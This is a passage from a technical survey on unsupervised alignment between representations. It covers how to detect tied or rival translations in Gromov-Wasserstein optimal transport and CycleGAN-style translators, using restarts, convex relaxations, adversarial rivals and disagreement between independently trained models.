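A blurred row, in which an item's weight is spread over several partners, is hard to interpret from one plan. An entry of 0.189 could come from a gap of 0.1 or 1, depending on the smoothing. Solving again with less smoothing distinguishes these gaps from a tie, because only a tie stays blurred.

Noise in the costs can hide a real gap between the two matchings or create a false one. Suppose each of the four costs has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap then has a standard deviation of 0.1. A true gap of 0.1 can shrink to almost nothing and look like a tie, and about 16% of the time the wrong matching has the lower measured cost. If the true gap is zero, the measured gap exceeds 0.1 in either direction about a third of the time, and smoothing of 0.01 then puts over 99% of the weight on one matching. Resampling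 the data and solving again at the same smoothing exposes the false gap, because the favored matching changes from one resample to the next.

### When the costs depend on the plan

None of this carries over safely to Gromov-Wasserstein alignment. Take the smallest possible case, two items a distance of 1 apart in each representation, all with weight ½. Both matchings preserve the distance, so both have an objective of 0. Now mix them, with a share $t$ of the weight on the swapped matching. The objective is

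$$L(t) = 2t(1-t)$$

which rises to 0.5 for an even mixture. Splitting an item between two separate partners has a cost, because the item's distance to itself is 0 and the distance between its partners is 1. In ordinary optimal transport a tie is a flat stretch of equally good plans, but here it is two low points with a hill between them.

Rioux and colleagues prove more generally that if the lowest objective is zero, and no two items within a representation have the same distances to everything, then every optimal plan is a one-to-one matching, so a mixture of two is never optimal. For squared straight-line distances, Ryner, Kronqvist and Karlsson's *Globally solving the Gromov-Wasserstein problem for point clouds* (2023) shows that the objective is concave over the whole set of plans. A mixture of two plans therefore never has a lower objective than the weighted average of their objectives,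 so some one-to-one matching is always among the best plans, even if the fit is imperfect.

The hill defeats any test that starts from one solution and looks around it. A natural test is to freeze the current plan, compute what each match would cost with everything else held in place, and apply the procedures for fixed costs. For the two items, freezing the unswapped matching gives this table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

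The swapped plan has exactly the same objective value as the present one. The match looks firmly fixed in this table because the table gives the swapped plan a cost of 2 and the present one a cost of 0.

The six shades of grey from the section on tolerances show the same effect. The correct matching had an objective of 2.40. Exchanging only black and white raises it to 948, and exchanging only charcoal and light grey raises it to 947. Making both exchanges and swapping the two mid greys as well reverses the whole scale and brings the objective down to 2.93, so the reversal scores well only when it is complete. If each pairing added a fixed amount to the objective, any reassignment that raised the total only slightly would be made of parts that each raised it only slightly, and a search through small changes could find them.

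Real shapes have many such local minima. When Houry and colleagues matched two poses of a human body, their solver reached 25 distinct minima from different starting points. These corresponded to permutations of body parts, and left-right symmetry was the dominant pattern.

Smoothing guarantees a unique plan here only if it is strong enough to outweigh the objective's downward curve. In the two-item case, smoothing below 1 leaves two equally good plans. At 0.5, each puts about 98% of its weight on one of the matchings. At 1 or above, the only best plan is an even mixture of the matchings, which gives no information about which item matches which. Rioux and colleagues give a general threshold above which the smoothed plan must be unique. In this case that threshold is 4, which is sufficient but higher than necessary.

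Houry and colleagues point out that a widely used smoothed solver can oscillate between distinct plans without converging, so oscillation alone doesn't prove a tie. Smoothing also biases the distance, so that the distance from a representation to itself is no longer zero. Subtracting the average of the two representations' self-distances corrects this, but with too much smoothing the corrected distance can be zero even for representations that differ.

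### Ties between distance-preserving maps

Demetci and colleagues illustrate a tie with a 6 that becomes a 9 when rotated. The items in that example are the points of ink in one digit, whereas in their experiment with two digit collections each item is a whole image. The objective depends only on each image's distances to the other images in its collection, so a 6 and a 2 aren't interchangeable just because they are near mirror images. A tie would require that exchanging the 6s and 2s leaves their distances to all the other digits nearly unchanged. The method's confusion of the two digits is consistent with such a tie, but a solver stuck at a poor local minimum could also produce it. Comparing the objective value of the returned plan with that of the correct one would distinguish the two explanations.

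A second method in the same experiment made different mistakes. It matches images and pixels at the same time, and its objective doesn't change when the pixels are reordered. It confused 3 with 5, since reflecting only the top half of a 5 roughly gives a 3. Running two objectives with different symmetries and comparing the results is an easy way to find suspicious matches, because each can reveal errors the other misses. Demetci and colleagues combined the two objectives, which reduced both kinds of confusion (a later section covers such uses of feature information).

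### Proving that a plan is the best one

A proven global optimum would at least rule out a better translation. No polynomial-time method can find one for every problem unless P = NP. Many papers had asserted this, but Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026), in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*, give what they believe is the first correct formal proof. The problem is hard even for simple graphs of the same size with equal weights.

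*A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026) gives a more elementary proof that is also relevant to ties. One representation is a ring of items in which neighbours are slightly closer than the rest. The other is an arbitrary network in which linked items are slightly closer than unlinked ones. The best matching maps as many pairs of ring neighbours as possible to linked pairs in the network, so finding it shows whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every item exactly once.

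If the network has several Hamiltonian cycles, each gives an equally good matching. Some of these ties come from rotating or reversing the ring. Others needn't come from any symmetry, because a large random network almost always has many Hamiltonian cycles and no automorphism except the identity. Testing either dissimilarity matrix for symmetry can't predict the ties that don't come from one. Such ties occur only when the best objective is above zero, because if two matchings both fit perfectly, applying one and then the inverse of the other is always an automorphism.

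Some methods can prove that a particular plan is optimal. *Semidefinite Relaxations of the Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the products $P_{ij}P_{kl}$ in the objective with a separate table that has to satisfy only some of the constraints that real products satisfy. The relaxed problem is convex, and its minimum can't exceed the true one, so a plan whose objective equals this lower bound is globally optimal. In the paper's tests on random point clouds, the bound was usually tight, while a standard local solver often stopped at a suboptimal plan. With ten points, the local solver reached an objective of 1.14 and the relaxation found a plan with 0.46.

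The main obstacle is computing time. The extra table has a row and a column for every possible match, so it is $400 \times 400$ for 20 points. Solving a problem of that size took 216 seconds, while the local solver took about a thousandth of a second. Chen and colleagues used general-purpose software, and a specialised solver should be faster.

A certificate proves that no matching is better, but another may be equally good. Ties can make the certificate appear to fail. In the two-item case, the lower bound of 0 is exact, but the relaxed problem also accepts the average of the two matchings as a solution. That average has a true objective of 0.5, so comparing it with the bound wrongly suggests that the relaxation is loose. It is better to compare each matching with the bound separately, which shows that both reach 0 and are therefore tied for best.

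The relaxation can also rule out distant rivals. Solving it again with the constraint that the plan lie at least a chosen displacement from the first one gives a new lower bound. If this bound exceeds the best objective by more than the tolerance, no rival exists at that displacement or beyond. Restarts cannot prove this, however many are run, but the bound may be too low to settle the question.

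Ryner and colleagues can certify the best objective, to within a tolerance, for larger sets with thousands of points, provided the points have few dimensions and the objective uses squared straight-line distances. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best objective and narrows the gap until it is within the tolerance. It searches a space of $d_X d_Y + 1$ dimensions, where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the dimensions of the two sets. This gives 10 dimensions for two sets of points in three dimensions, but 589,825 for two 768-dimensional representations. In their example, one set is symmetric under reflection, so there are two global optima, and the algorithm stops at one of them.

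### Testing whether an exact match exists

A statistical test can address a related question, whether two finite structures are the same up to relabelling, given only samples from each. Rioux, Goldfeld and Kato (2024), in *Limit Laws for Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment with Applications to Testing Graph Isomorphisms*, worked out how the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between two samples fluctuates when the items are points in ordinary space. The fluctuations generally don't follow a normal distribution, and the ordinary bootstrap gives wrong answers for them. (Bootstrapping the difference between two finished correspondences avoids this problem, because it doesn't minimise again on each resample.)

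The 2026 duality paper extends the theory to any finite set with any table of dissimilarities. It rewrites the alignment as a search over ordinary transport problems, each with its own cost table. This yields solvers with proven convergence rates for the smoothed problem, but the outer search is still non-convex in general, so a solver may converge to a plan that isn't the best one.

The test multiplies the distance (raised to the power used in the objective) by the square root of the sample size. It rejects an exact match if the result is larger than chance would explain. Simulating the chance distribution requires only linear programmes. If the structure has no symmetry, the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the samples grow. If the structure is symmetric, the test rejects a true match less often than intended, because each equivalent matching gives the minimisation another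 way to reach a low value and the simulated threshold doesn't account for this.

The test has limited use for checking a translation. Two structures can pass it whether they have one exact correspondence or fifty. It accounts for randomness in how often each item appears in the samples, but two neural networks usually see a fixed set of items and differ in the distances between those items. The test also requires the global minimum of the alignment problem. A local solver that stops too early gives too large a distance, which can make the test reject two structures that match perfectly.

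## Unpaired data: running the solver from many starting points

When a set is too large for anyone to certify a global optimum, the practical way to look for rival translations is to run the solver many times from different starting points. Many researchers already do this to avoid poor local minima, but they usually keep the run with the lowest objective and ignore the others, so they would miss a tie.

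### Drawing the starting points

A starting point is a transport plan with the right row and column sums. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) fill a table with random numbers between 0 and 1 and rescale it until the sums are right. In *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport*, Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025) do much the same and also run the solver from its default start.

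In a large random table of this kind, the entries mostly average out, so every start lies close to the even plan, which spreads each item's weight equally over all the targets. With $N$ items, a random start is only about $0.58/\sqrt{N-1}$ times as far from the even plan as a one-to-one matching is, which is 6% for 93 items and 1.3% for 1,854. The solver's first step then depends mostly on each item's average distance to the others, and many runs may follow nearly the same path. Starting some runs from random one-to-one matchings gives more variety.

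Solvers commonly start from the even plan by default, but it is a bad start for a symmetric set. In the earlier example with two items on each side, the even plan is at the top of the hill between the two matchings. The slope there is zero, so a solver that follows the slope stays at that point.

A test for ties should keep the representations fixed and restart only the alignment step, because retraining produces new representations, which may have different translations. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) describes a system that first trains phrase vectors in each language and then aligns them. Ten more runs of the alignment step alone gave nearly the same results, but repeating the whole pipeline, including vector training, made the results of two experiments vary considerably. Retraining is also a useful check, but its results belong on a separate plot.

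### How many runs are enough

If each run reaches a particular solution with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A solution that 5% of runs reach has a 36% chance of going unseen in 20 runs and a 4.6% chance in 60.

| Share of runs that reach the solution | Missed after 20 runs | Missed after 60 runs | Missed after 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
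| 5% | 36% | 4.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 4.9% |

About $3/p$ runs reduce the chance of missing a particular solution to 5%. If there are several rare solutions, the chance of missing at least one of them is higher.

We can't know $p$ for a solution we haven't seen, but we can estimate the chance that the next run will find something new. The share of runs that ended in a solution no other run found is a good estimate of this chance, called the Good-Turing estimate. If 12 of 60 runs ended in such solutions, about one in five further runs would probably find another new one, so 60 runs were too few.

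A solution that the solver rarely finds may fit as well as a common one, or better. How often a solution appears depends on how many starting points lead to it, which in turn depends on the solver and how it was started. Frequency is therefore not a valid basis for choosing between solutions that fit equally well.

Exact symmetries are easy to detect. If the starting points favour no item and the solver treats all items alike, relabelling a start relabels the result in the same way, so symmetric solutions turn up equally often. On the ring of nine hues, two runs that both reach one of the 18 best matchings agree only one time in 18, so the tie is obvious almost immediately, although seeing all 18 takes 63 runs on average. Near-tied solutions that aren't related by a symmetry may not turn up equally often, and the solver may reach one of them very rarely.

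### What to save and how to plot it

A useful record of each run includes the random seed, the solver's settings, the final plan and its objective without any smoothing term. For 1,854 items, 500 full plans need about 14 gigabytes. Saving only each item's main partner reduces a plan to 1,854 numbers, which is enough to compute displacements.

Each plan also needs a check that its rows and columns have the right sums. Xu and Kanan found that with nine items and very little smoothing, the entries of the plan became so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The solver then returned a distance of zero, and a procedure that keeps the plan with the lowest objective would keep that empty plan over every real one. Recomputing the objective doesn't help, because a plan that moves nothing has an objective of zero. With more smoothing the plan became completely even, so they found no usable setting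 and switched to a solver without smoothing.

The most useful plot has one point per run, with the objective on the vertical axis and the displacement from the best run on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the tolerance. Unlike an accuracy plot, this plot doesn't require knowing the true correspondence. In the grey-scale example, matchings A and B would appear at the left edge, and the reversed matchings C and D would appear at almost the same heights but at a displacement of about 0.53.

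Two points in the same place on this plot can represent different solutions. If the best run on the ring of nine hues finds the true matching, rotations by one place clockwise and anticlockwise each have a displacement of 0.35 from it, but 0.65 from each other. The clustering therefore has to use the displacements between all pairs of near-optimal runs, with the cutoff rule from the section on tolerances.

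### Three patterns in the plot

The reassuring pattern is a single cluster of many runs at the lower left, with every other run above the tolerance line. It means the solver keeps finding the same translation and has found no rival that fits as well. More runs make it less likely that a rare rival was missed. After 60 runs, for example, a rival that turns up in 5% of runs would probably have appeared. This assumes that the starting points were varied, since 60 runs from nearly the same place provide little more evidence than one.

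A tie appears as two or more clusters at the same height but far apart horizontally. The lowest point may belong to any of them, and a second batch of runs could well put it in another. Cluster size doesn't matter, since even a single run far to the right and below the tolerance line is a rival solution. Recomputing its objective from the saved plan can confirm this.

The hardest pattern to interpret is a scatter in which no solution repeats. The solver may be getting stuck in a different poor minimum each time, or the runs may differ only in how they match near-duplicates. In the second case, clustering the solutions by displacement removes the scatter.

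Scattered results can also mean that the items have no exact partners. In *Uncovering Challenges of Solving the Continuous Gromov-Wasserstein Problem*, Aramayo-Carrasco, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2023) point out that most published tests use a target set made up of the source items' partners in shuffled order. When they drew the two sets independently, existing solvers failed to learn meaningful plans. Independent samples have no true item-by-item matching for the runs to converge on, so it is better to fit a map to each run's plan and compare how the maps translate new inputs.

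### Telling a search failure from a tie

When runs disagree, the search may be inadequate, or several solutions may fit equally well. Xu and Kanan could separate these explanations because they ran their restart experiment on both real colour judgements and the symmetric ring. Each time, they kept the solution with the lowest objective and compared it with the true matching.

| Set of items | Result with 5 restarts | Result with 320 restarts |
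|---|---|---|
| People's similarity judgements of nine colours | 62% exact recovery | 100% exact recovery |
| Similarity judgements of 93 colours | displacement 0.155 | displacement 0.052 |
| Synthetic ring of nine hues | displacement 0.638 | displacement 0.623 |

For the judgements of nine colours, the problem was in the solver's search. Five restarts recovered the true matching 62% of the time. If the restarts are independent and the true matching has the lowest objective, each run had about an 18% chance of finding it, and twenty restarts would find it about 98% of the time.

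Xu and Kanan repeated the alignment 300 times on each of the nine-colour sets. Every solution on the ring was an exact rotation or reflection with an objective of zero, which confirmed that the ring had a true tie. The alignment found the true matching every time on the judgements.

The judgements don't produce a tie, even though the colours were evenly spaced around the hue circle, because people don't perceive the circle as perfectly even. Rotating the colours changes the table of judgements by 0.26 of its size, compared with at most 0.003 if distance depends only on position on the hue circle. A symmetric design is a reason to suspect a tie, and restarts on the real data can show whether one exists.

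Without a known true matching, nobody can measure recovery, but a similar test is possible. Divide 320 runs into 64 batches of five and take the best run of each batch. In a search failure, the winners have different objectives, and the ones with the lowest objectives tend to agree with each other. In a tie, the winners have the same objective and still disagree. Larger batches made from the same runs show whether the disagreement shrinks as the search improves. (The next section describes a case where keeping the best of four restarts barely reduced the number of failures.)

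### What the Gromov-Wasserstein studies keep

Several studies that compare people with AI models search widely for solutions but report very few of the ones they find. Two come from the group behind Oizumi Lab's *Toolbox for Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWTune)*, software that automatically tries many smoothing values to find good local minima.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, compared how people and language models judge the similarity of 93 colours. They averaged the ratings of 426 people with typical colour vision, and gave GPT-4 the colours as text codes. They ran the solver 500 times with different smoothing values and random starts, and kept the plan with the lowest objective. This plan matched 85 of the 93 colours correctly (91.4%), compared with about 1% expected by chance. The same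 procedure matched 11.8% for the older GPT-3.5 and 4.3% for the CIELAB colour space.

Their scatter plots show each run's objective against its smoothing value, coloured by the share of correct matches. In the plot for GPT-4, runs with low objectives tended to have high matching rates. This is some evidence against a tie, because a rotated or reflected solution would appear as a run with a low objective and a poor matching rate. The plot can show this only because the researchers know the correct matches. In a real translation problem, displacement from the best run would have to replace the matching rate.

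The low scores for GPT-3.5 and CIELAB are harder to interpret. Most of the GPT-3.5 errors swapped a colour with a similar one, so the displacement is probably small even though few matches are exact. The errors in the best CIELAB plan had no such pattern. That plan could fit exactly as well as the correct matching, fit better than it, or be a poor local minimum that fits worse. Comparing the objectives of the two matchings would distinguish these cases, as with the confused digits in the previous section.

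Takahashi and colleagues used a much larger set, 1,854 everyday objects, and compared human similarity judgements with 27 vision networks. For each network they tried 500 smoothing values between 0.0001 and 0.001, each from a new random start. They again selected the plan with the lowest objective, computed without the smoothing term, but also reported the plan with the most correct matches.

The two plans were often very different. A few CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, did well in both plans, and the best matched 26.2% of the objects in its lowest-objective plan. For most of the other networks trained with labels or captions, the lowest-objective plan was no better than chance, although another run usually matched around 10% of the objects (about 185). The two plans appear as separate circled points in the scatter plot for one CLIP model. Networks trained on images alone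 stayed near chance even in their best-matching plan, with a maximum of 1.46%.

The best of 500 plans can look good by chance, so Takahashi and colleagues simulated the same selection with random plans, and 10% is far above what that produces. The better plans were therefore not just luck, but the usual rule would have discarded them because their objectives were higher than the minimum. That difference might be within the noise. Bootstrapping it would show whether the worse matching really fits the data better.

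These 500 runs also use different smoothing values, and a search program picks each new value partly from earlier results. The runs therefore aren't independent, and the share that reaches a solution doesn't estimate $p$ for any one setting. A cleaner design would use the search to choose a few good smoothing values, then do at least 60 independent runs at each. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* uses a routine similar to the original 500 runs, trying 500 smoothing values over a wider range and keeping only the lowest-objective plan.

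### Unstable training in text-embedding translators

Restarts take far more compute when the translator is a neural network. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates the vectors of one text encoder into those of another without paired data. It trains the translator against other networks that are trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and it penalises round trips that don't return to the starting vector.

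This kind of training is sensitive to its random starting weights, so Jha and colleagues trained several versions and kept the best. To measure this sensitivity, they trained 15 translators for a pair of encoders built on the same underlying model and 15 for a pair built on different ones. They counted a run as successful if the nearest vector to a translation was the right one at least 80% of the time. With related encoders, 14 runs succeeded and the other reached 72%. With unrelated encoders, only 3 succeeded.

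If the true success rate is 20%, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Jha and colleagues stopped each of these test runs after two days, so 14 runs would take about 28 days on one graphics processor. The 20% estimate is also imprecise, because fifteen runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%. At 4%, it is more likely than not that all 14 runs would fail.

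This looks like a search failure, because the successful runs agree with each other. Two translators that are each right on at least 80% of the texts must both be right, and so agree, on at least 60% of them. The success rate alone can't rule out that some failed runs found the same wrong translation. Comparing the failed translators with each other would test this, as would checking whether any of them had a training loss as low as the successful ones. Some failed runs may also have needed more training, since all runs had the same fixed amount.

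Earlier methods for translating single words had the same problem. *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018) cites results for one adversarial method whose English-to-Greek precision ranged from 0% to 45% depending on the starting weights. The paper's own experiments aligned two sets of English word vectors, and it attributes the failures there to local optima rather than a lack of capacity in the translator.

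*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) avoids adversarial training. Like the method Schnaus and colleagues used for images and captions, it clusters the vectors and matches the cluster centres 30 times, then combines the results. Each matching is the best of 30 random starts. It then fits a linear map and refines it. A complete run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

Dar ran the method three times for each pair of encoders, and the final accuracies were almost identical. Three runs are too few to find rare alternatives, since a solution that 5% of runs reach has an 86% chance of being missed. However, Dar also tried many other settings and saw failures for only one pair of encoders, gtr and gte. In those runs, accuracy fell to about 90%, and the right text ranked between fifth and tenth on average among the candidates. Using 30 clusters instead of 20 made the failures rarer but didn't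 eliminate them. These failures don't look like different translations that fit equally well, because a map that is still right 90% of the time is a worse version of the correct translation.

Combining the 30 matchings works well when their errors are scattered, because the errors mostly cancel out. If the matchings split between two consistent alternatives, the combination would blend them, and the refinement would probably settle on one without showing that the other existed. Saving the 30 matchings and comparing them before they are combined would reveal the split with almost no extra work. The comparison has to use the texts that each matching pairs up, not the clusters, because the clusters change each time.

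## Comparing independently trained translators and searching for a rival

Researchers can compare two translators trained on the same unpaired data even when nobody knows the right translation. If both fit well but translate the same input differently, the data allow more than one translation. For one widely used family of neural translators, a theorem gives the number of translators that fit perfectly, and researchers can modify the training objective to search for the one furthest from the translator they have already trained.

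### Counting the perfect translations

CycleGAN, a method for translating images between two collections without matched examples, trains two networks together. $G$ translates from the first collection, $X$, to the second, $Y$, and $F$ translates back. One part of the loss measures how much the translated items, as a group, differ from real items in the target collection. The other measures how far a round trip, $F(G(x))$ or $G(F(y))$, ends from its starting point. The text-embedding translator vec2vec uses the same two kinds of loss.

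Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, study the solutions with a loss of exactly zero. They define an automorphism of $X$ as an invertible map $\varphi$ from $X$ to itself that leaves all probabilities unchanged. Unlike an automorphism of a dissimilarity matrix, it may change distances. If the pair $(G, F)$ has zero loss, then so does $(G \circ \varphi,\ \varphi^{-1} \circ F)$. Applying $\varphi$ first doesn't change the distribution of the inputs, so the outputs still look like $Y$, and the round trip still works:

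$$\varphi^{-1}(F(G(\varphi(x)))) = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x)) = x$$

They also prove the converse, that exactly one automorphism leads from any perfect translation to any other. The theorem says that the automorphisms act "freely and transitively" on the perfect translations. "Transitively" means that at least one automorphism leads from any perfect translation to any other, and "freely" means that at most one does. There are therefore exactly as many perfect translations as automorphisms.

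For a small example, suppose a translator sees isolated colour words in English and French, and the matching words are equally common in both languages:

| Frequencies of red, green and blue | Automorphisms | Perfect translations |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | Identity only | 1 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | Identity, and swapping green with blue | 2 |
| One third each | Every reordering | 6 |

With the middle row's frequencies, a translator that sends green to "bleu" and blue to "vert" has the same loss as the correct one.

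Continuous data are always ambiguous in this way. Moriakov and colleagues prove that any ordinary probability distribution with a continuous part has an automorphism besides the identity. On a line, for example, one can swap the value at the 10th percentile with the value at the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on. If the data form a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in all directions, any rotation about its center leaves the distribution unchanged.

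Neural networks can't learn every such map, since many of them send nearby points far apart. However, Moriakov and colleagues show that smooth automorphisms exist under mild conditions, and that networks can learn them. When they used CycleGAN to translate a collection into itself, where the correct translation changes nothing, it could learn a different automorphism.

A common remedy is to add a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, on how far each network moves its input. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss with this penalty, and let $C$ be the most by which $\varphi^{-1}$ can stretch a distance. Then

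$$\mathcal{L}(G \circ \varphi,\ \varphi^{-1} \circ F) \le \max(C, 1)\,\mathcal{L}(G, F) + 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \varphi(x) - x \rVert$$

If $\alpha$ is small, the penalty barely discourages automorphisms. Moriakov and colleagues note that $\alpha$ has to be small when the two collections look very different, as two types of medical scan do, because a good translation must change its input a lot. The penalty also requires both collections to lie in the same space, which two models' representations usually don't.

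Following the proof of the converse, a researcher can compare two translators by translating an item with the second and bringing it back with the first one's return network. The combined map, $F_1 \circ G_2$, is the automorphism that links them. In the colour example, if the first translator is correct and the second swaps blue and green, the second sends green to "bleu" and the first returns it as blue. Because the result is in the original representation, the researcher can see which items were swapped without being able to read the other representation.

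Real translators have losses above zero, so even a translator and its own return network don't map $x$ exactly back to itself. The distance from $x$ to $F_1(G_2(x))$ is evidence of a different translation only if it is clearly larger than the distance from $x$ to $F_1(G_1(x))$.

### Training a rival on purpose

Restarts find a different translation only if a random start happens to lead to one. Benaim, Galanti and Wolf (2017), in *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation*, introduced a more direct test, training a second translator to fit the data while differing as much as possible from the first.

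Let $\mathcal{D}(G_2)$ measure how much the second translator's outputs differ, as a collection, from real items on the other side. Let $R(G_1, G_2)$ be the average distance between the two translators' outputs for the same inputs. The second translator minimises

$$\mathcal{D}(G_2) - \lambda R(G_1, G_2)$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on making the second translator differ from the first. For each dataset, Benaim and colleagues used the largest $\lambda$ that kept $\mathcal{D}(G_2)$ below 0.2, so 0.2 acts as the tolerance. The search is a neural version of looking for the near-optimal transport plan that differs most from the first.

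The distance between the two translators helps bound the first one's error. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of translators that meet the threshold, and $y$ the true translation. If the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, then

$$R(G_1, y) \le \max_{G \in \mathcal{P}} R(G_1, G) + \min_{G \in \mathcal{P}} R(G, y)$$

To see why, let $G^*$ be the member of $\mathcal{P}$ closest to the truth. The distance from $G_1$ to the truth is at most the distance from $G_1$ to $G^*$ plus the distance from $G^*$ to the truth. The distance from $G_1$ to $G^*$ can't exceed the distance from $G_1$ to the furthest member of $\mathcal{P}$, which we estimate using the rival.

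Nobody can measure the last term without paired data, so Benaim and colleagues assume that it is small. They reason that the correct translation tends to be one of the simplest that fit. More precisely, they assume that every class of networks able to fit the data, including the smallest, contains a well-fitting translator close to the correct one.

They illustrate this with points spread evenly along a diagonal line from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$. The target is an L shape with arms from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$. Infinitely many maps spread the line evenly over the L, but a network with a single layer of two units can produce only two of them. Both bend the line at its midpoint and lay one half along each arm, and they differ only in which half goes on which arm.

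Simplicity rules out infinitely many alternatives here but still leaves two maps tied. The best rival to either map is the other one, at an average distance of 1 (adding the differences in both coordinates). The first translator's true error is either 0 or 1, depending on which map it learned. The bound is correct in both cases, but it can't be used to determine which one holds.

Network size also matters because of the role simplicity plays. Galanti, Benaim and Wolf (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs*, varied the number of layers in a network that turned photographs of men into photographs of women. Six or eight layers worked best. Smaller networks failed to produce women's faces, while larger ones produced faces that no longer corresponded to the inputs. A rival should have the same architecture as the original translator, since a smaller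 network might be unable to express an alternative that the original could have learned.

In the same paper, Galanti and colleagues call their earlier argument from simplicity "not rigorous". Their new theorem replaces the unmeasurable term with the smallest mismatch between outputs and real items among a restricted set of candidates, those whose error changes no faster than the correct answer. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the correct translation leaves them unchanged. The reversed translation, $h(x) = -x$, has an error of $-2x$, which changes twice as fast as the correct answer, so it isn't in the set.

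Galanti and colleagues write that both terms of the new bound can be estimated, but deciding which candidates belong to the restricted set requires knowing the true translation. If the training method could produce only reversed translations, the restricted set would be empty and the bound infinite, and this couldn't be detected from unpaired data. In practice, Galanti and colleagues use the current translator's mismatch, so the method still depends on an assumption. The theorem also holds only up to an unspecified constant factor.

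### How closely the rival tracked the true error

Benaim and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets: shoes to outlines, handbags to outlines, street scenes to labels, building fronts to labels, and aerial photographs to maps. All five had correct pairs available, which the researchers used only to measure the true error. For the translator, they tried both DiscoGAN, which is similar to CycleGAN, and DistanceGAN, which replaces the round trip with a requirement that distances between inputs correlate with distances between outputs.

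They computed the correlation between the rival's distance and the true error in three settings:

| What varied | DiscoGAN, five datasets | DistanceGAN, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| Number of layers | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.98 |
| The image being translated | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.51 to 0.98 |

The correlations over training time are probably the least informative, because the rival's distance and the true error can both fall as the translator improves. The results for individual images don't have this problem. In those results, the parts of the loss that compare outputs with real items had correlations of only −0.28 to 0.25 with the true error, so they were nearly useless for finding badly translated images. Part of the ordinary training loss correlated better than the rival's distance in only one of the 30 comparisons, where a round-trip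 loss on the building fronts had a correlation of 0.92, against 0.85 for the rival's distance.

To predict the error on a single image, Benaim and colleagues train a rival that fits the whole collection but differs from the first translator as much as possible on that image. They give that image half the total weight, which shortens training. Each image needs its own rival, so this version is practical only for a few important images.

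The building fronts had the lowest correlation in the table, 0.48. Benaim and colleagues explain that this dataset allows several reasonable translations. A rival far from a correct translator is still useful to someone looking for ties, because it shows that the data didn't determine the answer, in which case the translator's actual error depends partly on luck.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the rival's distance accurately estimates the error. A distance that was always three times the true error would correlate perfectly with it. The distance can also be too small, because training the rival is a non-convex problem and may stop before reaching the furthest alternative, so it makes sense to train several rivals from different starting weights. If a researcher already suspects a symmetry $\varphi$, they can evaluate $G_1 \circ \varphi$ without any training.

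### When disagreement equals the error

Simply comparing two independently trained models sometimes gives a good estimate of their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same classifier twice on the same data, changing only the randomness in training. The two versions disagreed on about the same share of new inputs as each got wrong.

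They explain this by calibration. Imagine training the model many times, and let $q_k$ be the share of runs that give answer $k$ to some input. Two random runs disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$. The runs are calibrated if answers chosen by 80% of runs are right 80% of the time, answers chosen by 20% are right 20% of the time, and so on. A random run is then wrong with probability

$$\sum_k q_k (1 - q_k) = 1 - \sum_k q_k^2$$

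which equals the rate of disagreement. If the runs split 80 to 20 between two answers, for example, both probabilities are 0.32.

Checking calibration requires correct answers, but disagreement is meant for cases where those answers are unavailable. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in a reply to the paper, show that calibration can deteriorate when new data differ from the training data. Disagreement is then a less reliable estimate of error on the data where an estimate would be most useful.

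Unpaired translators sometimes meet the condition. On the ring of nine evenly spaced hues, unbiased restarts return the 18 symmetric matchings equally often, and exactly two of those matchings send any given hue to any given place. Two random runs therefore disagree on eight ninths of the hues on average, which is also the average fraction that a single run gets wrong.

Suppose there are only two solutions, which differ on every item, and the solver returns the wrong one 90% of the time. Two runs disagree 18% of the time, even though each is wrong 90% of the time. If every run uses the same starting point and returns the same wrong solution, disagreement falls to zero.

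A weaker relationship holds without calibration. Whenever two translators disagree on an item, at least one of them must be wrong, provided the item has only one correct translation. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their rate of disagreement. For distances, the triangle inequality gives the same result:

$$\frac{R(G_1, y) + R(G_2, y)}{2} \ge \frac{R(G_1, G_2)}{2}$$

High disagreement thus proves that the error is high on average, but low disagreement doesn't prove that it is low.

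### Checking a translator against other pairs of models

Two runs on the same pair of models may share weaknesses. If several models of each kind are available, a researcher can also check whether translators between other models match the same items.

Yin and colleagues did this in November 2026 with seven vision encoders (two of them different outputs of the same model) and three text encoders, which make 21 pairs. They ran each pair with five random seeds, for 105 fits in total. No image used for fitting had its own caption among the texts. They counted a fit as a failure if, on average, more than 5% of the candidate captions ranked above an image's true caption.

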